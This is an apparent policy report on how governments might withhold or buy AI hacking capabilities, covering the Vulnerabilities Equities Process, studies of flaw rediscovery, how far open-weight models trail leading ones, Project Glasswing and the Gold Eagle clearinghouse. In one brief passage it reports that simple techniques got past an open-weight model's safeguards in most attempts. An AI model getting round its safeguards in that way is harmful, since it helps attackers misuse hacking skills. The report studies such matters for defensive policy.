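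A government can keep a flaw secret now and disclose it later, so it must also decide when to disclose. For example, a flaw might yield intelligence worth $1 million a month, while an enemy who found it would do $30 million of damage. If the enemy has a 2% chance of finding it each month, the expected damage is $600,000 a month, so the agency can justify keeping it secret. If better AI tools raise the chance to 5%, the expected damage is $1.5 million a month and the agency should disclose. But under the VEP, the government normally reviews its decisions only once a year, and at 5% a month the enemy has a 46% chance of finding the flaw between reviews.

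### China's reporting rule

China's 2021 rule requires companies to report flaws in their products to the government within 48 hours, so the maker already knows about a flaw when officials learn of it. In the United States, the VEP begins when the government knows about a flaw and the maker may not. Chinese officials don't have to decide whether to tell the maker, but they can decide whether to exploit the flaw before the maker has written a fix and customers have installed it. That can take a long time, and DeSombre Bernsen found that Chinese agencies are practised at attacking machines that nobody has updated. China has no public counterpart to the VEP, so outsiders can't tell who decides which of the reported flaws the intelligence services may use.

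The rule lets China see these flaws first without paying for them. It also gives companies a reason not to search their own products too carefully, because they only have to report the flaws they find.

The rules that the NSA drafted for AI companies in 2026 partly resemble China's in that companies might have to show the NSA any significant code-breaking finding first. Nothing in Reuters' account of the draft suggests that the NSA would then have to put the finding through an equities review. If it didn't, the United States would be copying the part of China's system that helps spies without applying the review that protects the public.

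### What a flood of AI-found flaws does to the VEP

In *After the Flood*, Healey and Michael Daniel (2026) argue that the United States must change how it keeps flaws for offensive operations because of the coming flood of AI-discovered vulnerabilities. Daniel wrote the White House's 2014 public explanation of how officials choose which flaws to disclose.

The numbers support their concern. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* cites a forecast that organisations will publicly catalogue about 66,000 flaws in 2026, or 181 a day. At that rate, they will catalogue 39 flaws, the number the VEP disclosed in a year, in about five hours. Part of the increase comes from clearing a backlog of old flaws, but AI is one of the main causes. *Policy Pulse* (2026) reports that by July Anthropic's Project Glasswing had found 6,202 high- or critical-severity flaws in more than 1,000 open-source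 projects. A board that spent ten minutes on each would need 26 working weeks.

The board didn't have to review those flaws, because Anthropic found them, not the government. But if the NSA uses its early access to new models to search foreign and domestic software for flaws, whatever it finds is a government discovery and should go through the VEP.

A strong default of disclosure would make this more manageable, because the board would discuss only the flaws that an agency asked to keep. If agencies asked to keep 1% of 6,202 flaws, the board would have 62 to discuss. However, a flaw that looks harmless on its own may be the missing step in a chain that lets an attacker into a phone. An agency would have to compare each new flaw with all the others it held before it could safely call any of them minor. The security company Rapid7 has called for an updated VEP and wants public records of flaws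 to include the risk of chaining.

If AI shrinks the supply of exploits, as Ofonagoro reports it could, the few that still work will be worth more to agencies, which may then argue harder to keep each one secret. Some disclosures would also do little good. A paper featured in Schneier on Security's *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (2026) draws attention to old systems that their makers no longer support. Publishing a flaw in one of these mostly helps attackers, unless the government also pays someone to repair or replace the system.

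### Reviewing an AI capability

The VEP covers flaws in particular products, so it doesn't cover a model's skill at breaking into computers. The charter's questions would also be hard to apply to such a skill, because many of them assume that a maker can fix the problem once someone reports it. Anthropic can restrict Mythos and train it to refuse dangerous requests, but it can't remove the same skill from a model that a rival is training.

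The VEP also treats use and disclosure as alternatives, because an agency that exploits a flaw needs to keep it secret from the maker. The government doesn't face this choice with a model, since the NSA can use it against foreign networks while a hospital uses the same model to check its own. The VEP's charter offers little guidance on the harder question of who else gets access.

A single decision about a model covers thousands of flaws that it hasn't found yet, and the right decision for the model may be wrong for most of them. The government might have good reason to keep a model from the public but still send every flaw the model finds in Firefox to Mozilla the same day. It would be better to decide separately about the model and its findings. Findings could go to the software's makers by default, and an agency that wanted to keep one secret would have to justify it through the ordinary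 Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP).

A review of the capability itself would need at least these questions:

1. **What does the government have, and who else still has it?** A list of flaws, a copy of the weights and a promise of exclusive access need different decisions. If the developer still runs the model for other customers, the government can't bury it.
2. **What could people do with it that they can't do already?** Officials who had to answer this question in writing would have had to test Anthropic's claim about GPT-5.5 before they shut Fable off.
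3. **Can anyone remove the danger, and how long would it take?** For a weakness in encryption, companies can move to a different kind, which Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish by the middle of 2027. There may be no such date for a recipe for a pathogen.
4. **Who can use it in the meantime?** Giving access to more defenders means that more systems get repaired, but also that more people can steal or misuse the capability. The review should name the organisations that get access and explain how others can apply.
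5. **May the government use it to attack?** If so, the decision should set limits on the targets and say what happens to the flaws the agency finds along the way. The answer should also cover flaws that companies report to Gold Eagle, the federal clearinghouse for AI-found vulnerabilities described in *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), since companies may stop reporting if the NSA can exploit what they send.
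6. **What would end the secrecy?** A rival's release, a theft or an open-weight model with the same skill should reopen the decision within days. GPT-5.5 matched Mythos within weeks, so a yearly review would have come far too late.
7. **What does withholding cost, and who bears it?** The VEP considers the government's relations with industry but has no place for a developer's lost sales, or for the customers who would have used the model for something harmless.

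Sometimes the best decision will be to keep a capability secret and unused, as with a recipe for a pathogen that has no vaccine. The VEP makes little provision for this, because it is mainly a way to choose between using a flaw and getting it fixed. A review board would need the power to forbid anyone to use such a capability, including the agency that paid for it.

### An agency that both attacks and defends

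The NSA breaks into foreign systems and helps to protect American ones. In October 2026 it joined other agencies in advising organisations on how to prepare for incidents involving advanced AI (NSA, 2026). Its director decides which new models the June executive order covers. The agency also runs the VEP's secretariat, so in a buyout of an AI capability it could be the buyer, the main user and the organiser of the review.

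In *Cyber-sword v. cyber-shield*, Friedman, Moore and Procaccia regard these joint duties as a potential conflict of interest. The conflict may distort decisions about stockpiling, which in their game depend on δ, the harm from leaving the public exposed. They suspect that military commanders underestimate δ. An officer who collects intelligence sees what a secret flaw yields every week, but is much less likely to hear about the small businesses that criminals rob using the same flaw. In the 1978 dispute over the Phasorphone, the NSA's eavesdroppers prevailed over its defenders.

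Defenders of the arrangement reply that the government has a duty to use some flaws. Rob Joyce, the White House's cybersecurity coordinator when it published the charter, argued that agencies need them against "extremely capable actors whose actions might otherwise go undiscovered and unchecked", as the National Cryptologic Foundation's *Vulnerabilities in the Spotlight* (2017) reports. On this view, disclosing everything would also leave people less safe, because the government would miss attacks it could have stopped. During the Second World War, the Allies let some German attacks succeed to avoid revealing that they had broken German codes.

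Another argument for keeping attackers and defenders in the same agency is that people who attack systems know best which flaws are dangerous. The NSA lent its expertise to Microsoft during the development of Windows 7. Healey and Daniel recall that attackers did not always want to hoard flaws, and that the NSA's hackers wanted to disclose some because the flaws were so dangerous. If the government moved the defenders to a separate agency, they might never hear about the flaws that the attackers found.

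Shostack (2017), in *The Critical Difference Between Vulnerabilities Equities & Threat Equities*, believes that the government is obliged to share what it knows about flaws to strengthen everyone's systems. Most officials would not go that far. But even someone who agrees with Joyce that the NSA should look for flaws and use some of them can doubt that it should run the review. A department with no hackers of its own could run the secretariat, and the NSA would lose only administrative control. For AI buyouts, the separation should probably go further. If the office that bought capabilities had no authority to use them, an agency that wanted one for an attack would have to ask for it and give reasons.

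Congress has little means of checking how well the VEP works. The intelligence committees receive a classified report on how many flaws agencies submitted, excluded and disclosed. An aide to Senator Ron Wyden told Zero Day that the public still doesn't know how often the offensive agencies outvote the defensive ones, or how many decisions come from an appeal. Only the reporting duty is law, so an administration can rewrite the rest of the VEP as long as it notifies the committees. Healey told Zero Day that he could easily imagine the default changing from disclosure to secrecy.

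A law on buyouts could at least require the government to report yearly totals of what it bought, kept, used and released, and how much it paid. The totals would let Congress see whether a programme it had funded to protect the public was mainly supplying the NSA with weapons, but would reveal very little to foreign spies.

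## How long a withheld capability stays out of other hands

A buyout binds only the seller, so however strict the contract, its effect lasts only until someone else develops the same capability. To judge a price, officials need to know how soon that is likely to happen. Researchers have tried to measure this for software flaws and, more recently, for AI models.

### Two studies of rediscovery

Rediscovery happens when someone independently finds what another party already holds in secret. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a RAND Corporation study, Ablon and Bogart (2017) used the records of a private group that built exploits to check what had become of 207 exploits from 2002 to 2016. They found that about 40% relied on flaws that had since become public.

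Ablon and Bogart estimated how long such flaws last using the 127 exploits with known dates and a clear status. Many of these flaws were still secret, so nobody could know how long they would last, and the pair used a model that assumes the risk of exposure stays constant over time. They estimated an average life of 6.9 years, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.4 to 8.8 years. A quarter of the flaws became public within about 18 months, while another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. Neither the type of flaw nor the operating system reliably predicted which would last, so a buyer would struggle to tell which exploits deserved a high price.

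The private group had bought only nine of its exploits from outsiders, and seven of those had become public, after an average of about 1.4 years. Nine exploits are too few to prove much, but the result should worry a government that plans to buy, because a finder who suspects that a flaw will soon become public has a good reason to sell it.

Ablon and Bogart also calculated that other people expose a median of 5.76% of a stockpile's flaws in a year and 0.87% in 90 days, if the owner regularly discards those that have become public.

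Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) got higher figures in *Taking Stock*. They collected 2,679 flaws, nearly all of high or critical severity, reported in Chrome, Firefox, Android and the encryption library OpenSSL. At least two separate parties had reported 12.7% of the flaws overall, with rates of 10.8% for Chrome, 14% for Firefox and 21.9% for Android. The first version of the paper had put the rate as high as 19.6% in 2016. The researchers corrected their data after learning that some apparent duplicates in Chrome came from Google's automatic testing system or from one person reporting the same flaw twice.

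In both Chrome and Android, more than 60% of vulnerability rediscoveries happened within a month of the first report. Heartbleed had been in OpenSSL for years when two teams found it within days of each other.

### Why the two studies disagree

The studies looked at different kinds of flaws. RAND's private group chose flaws that made good exploits, and Ablon and Bogart suggest that such groups use different search methods from people who report flaws publicly. Herr and colleagues included any serious reported flaw, even those that a common testing tool could find. The kind of flaw seems to affect how often it is rediscovered. In figures Herr and colleagues obtained from Bugcrowd, a company that runs reward programmes for people who find flaws, 16.9% of the most severe flaws were rediscovered, compared with 28.1% of those one level down.

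The studies also covered different lengths of time. RAND could follow a flaw for years. Finders have little to gain from reporting a flaw that the maker has already fixed, so Herr and colleagues could count a second report only if it arrived before the fix became public. They think their figures are probably too low as a result.

The gap is smaller than it looks, though. If exploits face a constant risk of exposure and last 6.9 years on average, 13.5% of them will become public in the first year, which is close to the 12.7% that Herr and colleagues found and more than twice RAND's own yearly figure of 5.76%. RAND's yearly figure is a median across years that varied widely, and the stockpile it was based on included flaws that had disappeared when programmers rewrote the code. An agency that relied on the lower figure to justify keeping a new flaw secret might underestimate the risk by more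 than half.

Both studies also miss anyone who finds a flaw and keeps it secret. If Russian intelligence had found one of the private group's flaws and used it discreetly, RAND would have counted that flaw as undiscovered by anyone else. A government that buys flaws mainly to keep them from other governments should therefore treat all these rates as minimums.

### What AI has changed since 2017

Neither study covers flaws found by today's AI models, which search far faster than people did. The Firefox sample in *Taking Stock* contained 472 serious flaws from about four years. Mozilla found more than half as many, 271, with Claude Mythos Preview, though some of those may have been less serious.

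AI probably makes rediscovery more common as well. Herr and colleagues counted it as rediscovery when two parties found the same flaw with the same tool, and they noted that attackers are more likely to have a tool that is widely available. A popular AI model is widely available, so thousands of people can use it to search the same code. Their results will probably overlap more than those of human specialists who each have their own methods. The overlap won't be complete, because a model can find different flaws on different attempts.

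Attackers also need less time to exploit a known flaw. In RAND's data, the median time to build a working exploit was 22 days. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) tested GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to Firefox users. The model worked out the underlying flaws and built exploits for six releases of the browser, at about $1,000 each. A government that has bought a Firefox exploit may therefore lose exclusive use of it as soon as a fix appears in the public code, while users are still exposed.

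### How far open-weight models trail the leaders

When a government withholds a whole model, the most dangerous moment is probably the release of an open-weight model with the same capabilities, because nobody can then control who uses it. Several groups have estimated how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones, usually by finding when a closed model first performed as well as the open model does now.

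*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares models on an index of overall ability. On 3 December the best open-weight model was China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

The research group Epoch AI lists its own estimates in *Open-weight models*, including one for visual reasoning based on photographs of furniture assembly. Its hacking estimate comes from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The UK's AI Security Institute ran its own hacking tests for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) compares the length of tasks that models can handle.

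| Date | Source | What it measures | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | Overall ability | About 3 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | Overall ability | 4 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| September 2026 | Mozilla | Length of task | About 4.4 months |
| September 2026 | Epoch AI | Visual reasoning | About 7 months |
| October 2026 | Barry | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
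| December 2026 | Raschka | Overall ability | About 3 months |

The hacking figures should matter most to a government buying a hacking model, but they depend on the test. AISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June, matched models from four months earlier on short tasks that each test a particular skill. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it matched only a model from almost seven months earlier. AISI regards the second comparison as weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind.

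Open-weight models may not be further behind on hacking than on other skills. CAISI, the US federal office that tests AI models, judged GLM-5.2 to be about four months behind on hacking and six months behind overall. Estimates of the lag also depend on the test questions. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 tests and finds a lag of 8 to 10 months where the questions are private, but only 4 to 6 months where they are public. This may be because developers train their models to do well on the public questions.

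All these estimates measure past lags, whereas a buyer wants to know how long today's lead will last. Raschka's figure for Kimi was 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November, and it had grown to 93 days a month later only because nobody had released a better open-weight model. Meanwhile, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached a score of 368, which no open-weight model had matched, and nobody can yet say how long it will take for one to do so.

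If a government bought a model before its developer released it, the delay would be longer. Raschka compares only public models and notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. If internal models are about two months ahead of public ones, as the America First Policy Institute estimated for early 2026, a lag of six to seven months on hacking becomes eight to nine.

The delay could be shorter for a rival state, because a Chinese developer has its model before it publishes the weights. According to Abdullahi's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, Z.ai at first held back the weights of GLM-5.3 to finish its safety work. During that time criminals couldn't download the model, but the Chinese government could presumably have asked for access.

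### When several companies get there at once

Other leading companies usually catch up much sooner than open-weight developers do, as OpenAI did when GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview. AISI reports that these two models made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability since it began testing in 2023. Similarly, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI separately found the cryptographic weaknesses that became public in December.

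If one leading company has just developed a dangerous capability, the others may well be close to developing it, partly because they work on similar problems with similar methods and computers.

But a second company with the same capability doesn't necessarily put it in criminals' hands. OpenAI also controls access to its models and can refuse dangerous requests. An open-weight model with similar abilities, GLM-5.3, arrived about five months after Mythos, according to Anthropic's own account, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). In the paper's tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time.

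A contract with monthly payments therefore needs to specify which kind of competing model ends them. If any rival model had counted, a buyout of Mythos would have ended within weeks, and Anthropic could have released the model while criminals still had nothing like it. If only a comparable model without effective safeguards had counted, the payments would have lasted about five months, and the government would also have needed OpenAI to keep GPT-5.5 under control during that time.

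### From delay to price

A secret can also end early because someone steals or leaks the government's copy. Suppose that others will catch up after D years and that the copy leaks at a constant rate of m a year. The chance that it hasn't leaked by time t is e^(−mt). Adding up these chances from the purchase until D gives the average length of the secret:

expected delay = (1 − e^(−mD)) / m

A leak rate of 0.1, chosen for illustration, means just under a 10% chance of a leak each year. For a hacking model, D might be 6.5 months, the middle of Barry's range, which gives an expected delay of about 6.3 months. For a software flaw, RAND's average life of 6.9 years gives an expected delay of about 5.0 years. Leaks therefore shorten the delay by only about five days on average for the model, but by almost two years for the flaw. Tight security is worth much more for a secret that would otherwise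 last a long time.

The estimate of 5.0 years is too high, because the formula assumes that rediscovery happens on a fixed date. The 6.9 years is an average of short and long lifetimes, and a long-lived flaw has more time to leak. If others find the flaw at a constant rate of r a year, the expected delay is 1/(r + m). With r at 1/6.9, this comes to 4.1 years.

The most a buyer should pay is the harm prevented each month multiplied by the number of months of delay. For example, if a hacking model would cause $20 million of harm (an invented figure) each month it was publicly available, after subtracting the benefits to honest users, withholding it for 6.3 months would be worth about $126 million.

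The government should pay less if the developer would have held the model back anyway. If the developer already planned to wait four months, the purchase would add only about 2.4 months, worth $48 million. Anthropic withheld Mythos without payment, so a buyout might have added no delay.

### What happens as rivals multiply

If n independent rivals each find the capability at a rate of r a year, the expected delay is 1/(nr + m) years. The table assumes, again for illustration, that each rival working alone would take five years on average, so r is 0.2. The leak rate, m, is still 0.1 a year, and each month of delay is still worth $20 million.

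| Rivals | Expected delay | Most a buyer should pay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 months | $800 million |
| 2 | 24 months | $480 million |
| 5 | 10.9 months | $218 million |
| 10 | 5.7 months | $114 million |
| 20 | 2.9 months | $59 million |

Many rivals, even slow ones, shorten the delay a great deal, because it ends when the fastest one succeeds. The government could also try to pay the rivals to stop, but paying one of ten adds only about 0.6 months, worth $12 million, while paying one of two adds 16 months, worth $320 million. Each company would therefore rather wait until the others have signed, when its own promise to stop is worth far more.

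The table is too pessimistic in one respect, because real rivals aren't independent. If ten groups all rely on the same open-weight model, they will tend to succeed or fail together, so adding an eleventh shortens the delay very little. The delay then depends mostly on when that model becomes good enough, after which all ten groups may have the capability within days.

News of a buyout could also speed up rivals. If a company learns that the government has paid a large sum for a new attack on a common cipher, it knows that such an attack exists and roughly where to look. This is an argument for keeping purchases secret, even if that means somewhat less public scrutiny.

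### Are a few months worth buying?

Some security experts think withholding AI capabilities is already futile. In June 2026, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned that AI was making cyberattacks faster and more sophisticated. Srsly Risky Biz's *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* describes this warning as an admission that nobody can keep powerful hacking tools from malicious users any longer, and supports that conclusion.

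This was right about the direction but somewhat early. The following month AISI reported that GLM-5.2 was comparable to closed models from November and February, which came before the big jump that Mythos made in April. Criminals therefore couldn't yet download anything as good as Mythos. By the end of September they could, according to Fasano and colleagues, but by then the defenders with early access had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Anthropic has an obvious interest in presenting its decision as a success, and finding a vulnerability doesn't fix it. Still, defenders had a better tool than most attackers for several months.

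Whether those months are worth paying for depends on when the government expects the harm to occur. The calculation at $20 million a month assumes that harm builds up steadily and that each month of delay prevents some of it. But attackers might do most of their damage soon after they get a new tool, by breaking into every system that is still exposed. Suppose this would cost $1 billion. If defenders do nothing during the delay, the same loss happens 6.3 months later, and at an interest rate of 5% a year the delay is worth only about $25 million. If defenders fix 10% of the remaining exposed systems each month, the delay prevents almost half of the loss, or about $485 million. These figures are invented too, but they suggest that the government should know who will fix the systems before it agrees to a price.

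AISI describes the lag as "preparation time", and a few months can make a real difference for ordinary software flaws. Replacing weak encryption takes longer, and Anthropic and OpenAI expect to need until the middle of 2027. If the two companies found the weaknesses in October 2026, with models about two months ahead of any public one, and open-weight models took another three months to catch up, based on Raschka's overall figure, open-weight models could find the same weaknesses by March 2027. Using Barry's figure of six to seven months for hacking, they could find them by June or July.

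Neither lag measures skill at this kind of mathematics, and an attacker would also need enough computing power and a reason to look. But even the later date leaves the two companies little room for delays. Many hospitals and local governments, which have far fewer engineers, would probably still be using the old encryption.

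## What defenders can do with the delay

A delay prevents harm mainly if people use it to fix the weaknesses that attackers would exploit. The largest such effort in 2026 was Anthropic's Project Glasswing. The US government also opened Gold Eagle, its clearinghouse for flaws found by AI, and some companies planned to replace weak encryption.

### What Project Glasswing found and fixed

Anthropic launched Glasswing on 7 April with about 50 partners that build or maintain widely used software. The partners searched their own code with Mythos Preview, and Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that after a month most had each found hundreds of serious flaws. The network company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, including 400 of high or critical severity. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more members in over 15 countries, including suppliers of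 power, water and healthcare.

Nobody outside the partner companies knows how many of these flaws they fixed. The public evidence comes mostly from a parallel effort, in which Anthropic uses its models to search open-source software, whose code anyone can read and which volunteers often maintain. The model first produces a list of possible flaws. One of six outside security firms reproduces each flaw, judges how serious it is and writes a report. Anthropic sends the report to the maintainers, who release a fix, and users then install it. Some reports skip the outside firms, often because the maintainers asked for them unchecked. Anthropic (2026) gives these totals for 2 November:

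| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after a check | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers unchecked | 3,225 |
| Fixed by maintainers | 629 |

Human checking, which Anthropic calls "the rate limiting step", does limit how many reports go out, since the firms had checked only one in six of the possible flaws. But faster checking would mostly have lengthened the maintainers' queue, because they had fixed only about one in eight of the 5,087 flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. By May, several maintainers had told Anthropic that they were badly short of time, and some had asked it to slow down.

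Companies with paid staff fix their own code much faster. Mozilla fixed all 271 Firefox flaws it found with Mythos Preview. Business customers using one of Anthropic's public models fixed more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, counts only 217 open-source fixes, compared with Anthropic's 629. Just 15 of the 217 are new since early September. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Glasswing* that VulnCheck counted entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, while Anthropic's total also includes fixes by maintainers who never replied to its report.

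Even the higher count shows slow progress. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) puts it at 421 fixed flaws in early September, or about 26 a week. At that pace, maintainers would need more than three years to fix the other 4,458, even if Anthropic reported nothing new. By comparison, an open-weight model with abilities similar to Mythos arrived after about five months.

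Many of those reports may not need a fix, though. Garrity found that, among flaws rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. VulnCheck reports that the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's newer scanning service, rated six as low severity, and had yet to assess the other nine. Maintainers have to read a mistaken report before rejecting it, so unchecked reports take time away from fixing real flaws.

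VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 catalogued flaws it credits to Anthropic, and takes this as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. The low count could equally mean that maintainers fixed the flaws before criminals found them, which was the purpose of the delay. Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, complains that Anthropic publishes too little detail for outsiders to judge its claims.

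A fix also protects only the people who install it, and Anthropic doesn't know how many have. It usually waits about 45 days after a fix appears before publishing details of the flaw, to give users time to update. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that such waiting periods now protect people less, because AI agents can build an exploit from public clues.

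### Gold Eagle

In his June executive order, President Trump told agencies to set up a clearinghouse for software flaws, and the White House (2026) launched it in July as Gold Eagle. Its members include the Treasury Secretary and the heads of the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), according to the law firm Steptoe (2026).

Suppose ten hospitals pay for AI scans of the same medical software, and all ten scans find the same flaw. The software's maker could get ten reports in different formats, with no sign of which hospitals are most exposed. Under Gold Eagle, the hospitals would send their reports to an online system called VINCE. Software would merge the duplicates and rank the flaw against others. Analysts could then contact the maker and coordinate the fix, and the government would tell other hospitals that they need to install the fix.

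Carnegie Mellon University ran VINCE at launch. In September, CISA replaced it with a version the agency hosts itself, according to *New CISA-hosted VINCE-NT system revealed for coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (French, 2026).

Experts interviewed by Cybersecurity Dive in August doubted that Gold Eagle could handle much of the problem. Taking part is voluntary, and most researchers will keep reporting flaws directly to the software's maker. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, said that the Carnegie Mellon group had too few analysts, so reports could wait for weeks or months. She also thought the Treasury lacked the relationships with researchers that this work depends on. Alex Stamos, chief security officer at Corridor, saw no need for the programme, because private companies were already doing the job well and Congress had given the government's part of it to CISA.

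It is difficult to decide centrally which flaws to patch first. In Luta Security's *Gold Eagle*, Moussouris argues that a hospital, a bank and a federal agency need to install patches in different orders, because the same flaw threatens each of them differently. She also warns that a store of unpatched flaws would be a "bug jackpot" for hackers, who could break into one system instead of a thousand.

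Companies won't send the clearinghouse anything so sensitive unless they trust it, a point GovCIO Media's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* also makes. In late July, the law firm K&L Gates (2026) found that the administration had not explained what confidentiality companies would get or how officials would rank flaws. The NSA's membership in the clearinghouse is unlikely to reassure companies.

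Gold Eagle could still help if it saves maintainers work. Glasswing shows that they already have more reports than they can handle, so a clearinghouse that only collected more would make things worse. Dan Lorenc, who runs the security firm Chainguard, told Cybersecurity Dive that the government has an important role in telling people about a flaw and what they can do about it. Moussouris wants governments to also fund the people who maintain open-source software. She also wants the programme to compare how quickly flaws get fixed before and after it starts, since otherwise nobody will know whether it helped.

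### Replacing weak encryption

When a software maker fixes an ordinary flaw, it can send the same update to every customer. Replacing a type of encryption takes longer because both ends of a connection have to support the new method. An organisation has to find every place it uses the old method, update the software and replace equipment that can't run the new one. It then has to switch off the old method, because an attacker may otherwise be able to trick two machines into using it.

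Replacements have existed since August 2024, when NIST, the US standards agency, published its first three standards for quantum-resistant encryption. The weaknesses found in 2026 don't affect these standards, so one migration deals with both those weaknesses and future quantum computers.

The migration may have to go much faster than officials planned. A draft plan that NIST published in November 2024 would have barred the main older methods only after 2035. The warning from the NSA and technology companies in December 2026 gives organisations a reason to move sooner, as Anthropic and OpenAI plan to. Past migrations have been slow. Researchers showed in 2005 that SHA-1, a method for making digital fingerprints of files, was weaker than it should be, but in 2022 NIST gave federal agencies until the end of 2030 to stop using it.

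The cryptographer Michele Mosca devised a rule for when a migration to new encryption is too late. Let x be how long information has to stay secret, y how long the migration will take, and z how long until attackers can break the old encryption. If x + y is greater than z, some information is at risk, because a spy can record encrypted messages today and read them later.

Suppose a hospital needs three years to switch to stronger encryption, and attackers will be able to break its current encryption in eight months. A buyout or a pause in research that adds six months would give the hospital 14 months. For a payment code that is useless within minutes, the delay shortens the period of exposure from 28 months to 22. But medical records may have to stay private for 20 years. A spy who recorded them during the migration could still read them long before they stopped being sensitive, so the delay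 would barely help protect them.

The weaknesses found in 2026 put recorded messages at risk if they affect the encryption that kept those messages secret. If they affect only the method of proving who sent a message, an attacker can forge new messages but can't read old ones. Anthropic and OpenAI haven't published enough for outsiders to tell which is the case.

### Warning defenders about a capability

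Defenders can sometimes prepare for a capability without having access to it. O’Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024), in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, propose an early-warning system for AI, loosely based on the way researchers privately report software flaws. It would work as follows:

1. A finder, such as a developer or an independent researcher, gets evidence that a model can do something dangerous.
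2. The finder reports this to a coordinator inside the government. The law would require some reports, and others would be voluntary.
3. The coordinator assesses the report and passes it on if it is important enough.
4. Defenders decide what to do. These are mainly government agencies, organised in working groups with one agency in charge of each. They might look for weak points in the power grid, for example, while the developer restricts the model and companies that rent out computing power tighten their security.
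5. The public learns about the capability after the defenders have had as much time as possible to respond.

In one of their examples, a developer discovers before release that its model is good at hacking and works with the government to use that skill to protect critical infrastructure. Two years later, Glasswing was similar, except that Anthropic chose most of the defenders itself.

The system depends on finders knowing what to report. O'Brien and colleagues borrow a definition from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which covers help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, powerful hacking, and evading human control. Many experts they interviewed thought definitions like this were too vague. A company worried about liability might then report almost everything, while another might stay silent, unsure whether legal protections cover its report.

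President Trump revoked Biden's order in 2025, so AI companies had no such duty when they told officials about their progress in code-breaking. But a buyout could include these steps, because a government that buys a capability also becomes a finder. The contract could require the government to warn defenders within a fixed number of days, while the model or recipe stays secret.

### Biological weapons have no patch

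The second example from O'Brien and colleagues is an open-source biological design tool that becomes meaningfully better at designing pathogens. They expect governments to track progress and develop countermeasures gradually. Nobody can update people's immune systems overnight the way a software maker can patch millions of computers.

Vaccines take the longest. In January 2020, scientists published the genetic sequence of the virus that causes Covid-19, and Britain authorised the first fully tested vaccine almost 11 months later. That was exceptionally fast, and manufacturers then needed many more months to produce enough doses. If open-weight models catch up in biology as quickly as they do on most other measures, in three to ten months, a buyout that lasted only until then would probably end before a new vaccine was ready.

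DNA screening could improve during the delay. Many companies that make DNA to order check whether a customer has asked for part of a dangerous organism. In 2025 a group led by Microsoft researchers showed that AI could redesign known toxins so that screening software missed them. The software's makers closed most of the gap before the group published. The fix works much like a security patch, but it protects people only if an attacker has to buy DNA from a company that screens.

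Governments can also use the delay to improve detection, for instance by testing sewage for unfamiliar viruses. Detection gives doctors and vaccine makers an earlier start, though it doesn't stop an attack.

Some of these defences require more people to know the secret. A vaccine maker needs to know which pathogen to prepare for, and a screening company needs to recognise its DNA. Better air filters, protective masks and sewage testing work against many pathogens, so the people who install them don't need to see the recipe. A government that bought such a recipe could therefore pay for broad defences without revealing it, and share details with only a few laboratories. It would have to plan for years of secrecy, though the secret might not last that long.

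### Who gets early access

Anyone who gives some defenders a head start has to leave others out. Anthropic chose Glasswing partners whose software many others rely on, and estimates that an attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. New members must also meet its security requirements. These rules are sensible, but they favour large organisations. A small company that makes software for a few hundred clinics is unlikely to qualify, and it probably has fewer people to look for flaws.

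The unfairness is smaller when partners fix software that everyone uses. A clinic in a country with no Glasswing members still benefits when Mozilla repairs Firefox, as long as it installs the update. If it updates slowly, it may be worse off, because attackers can study the fix to find the flaw. Software made only in excluded countries gets no such help. Those countries' governments may also suspect that the United States will use the same model to attack them while its allies repair their own systems.

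Giving more organisations access during the delay also gives attackers more ways to get it. If each of n organisations has an independent chance p of letting an attacker use its access, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With an illustrative p of 0.1%, that chance is about 5% for 50 organisations, 18% for 200 and 86% for 2,000. Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will need the most advanced tools. At that scale, at least one attacker would almost certainly gain access.

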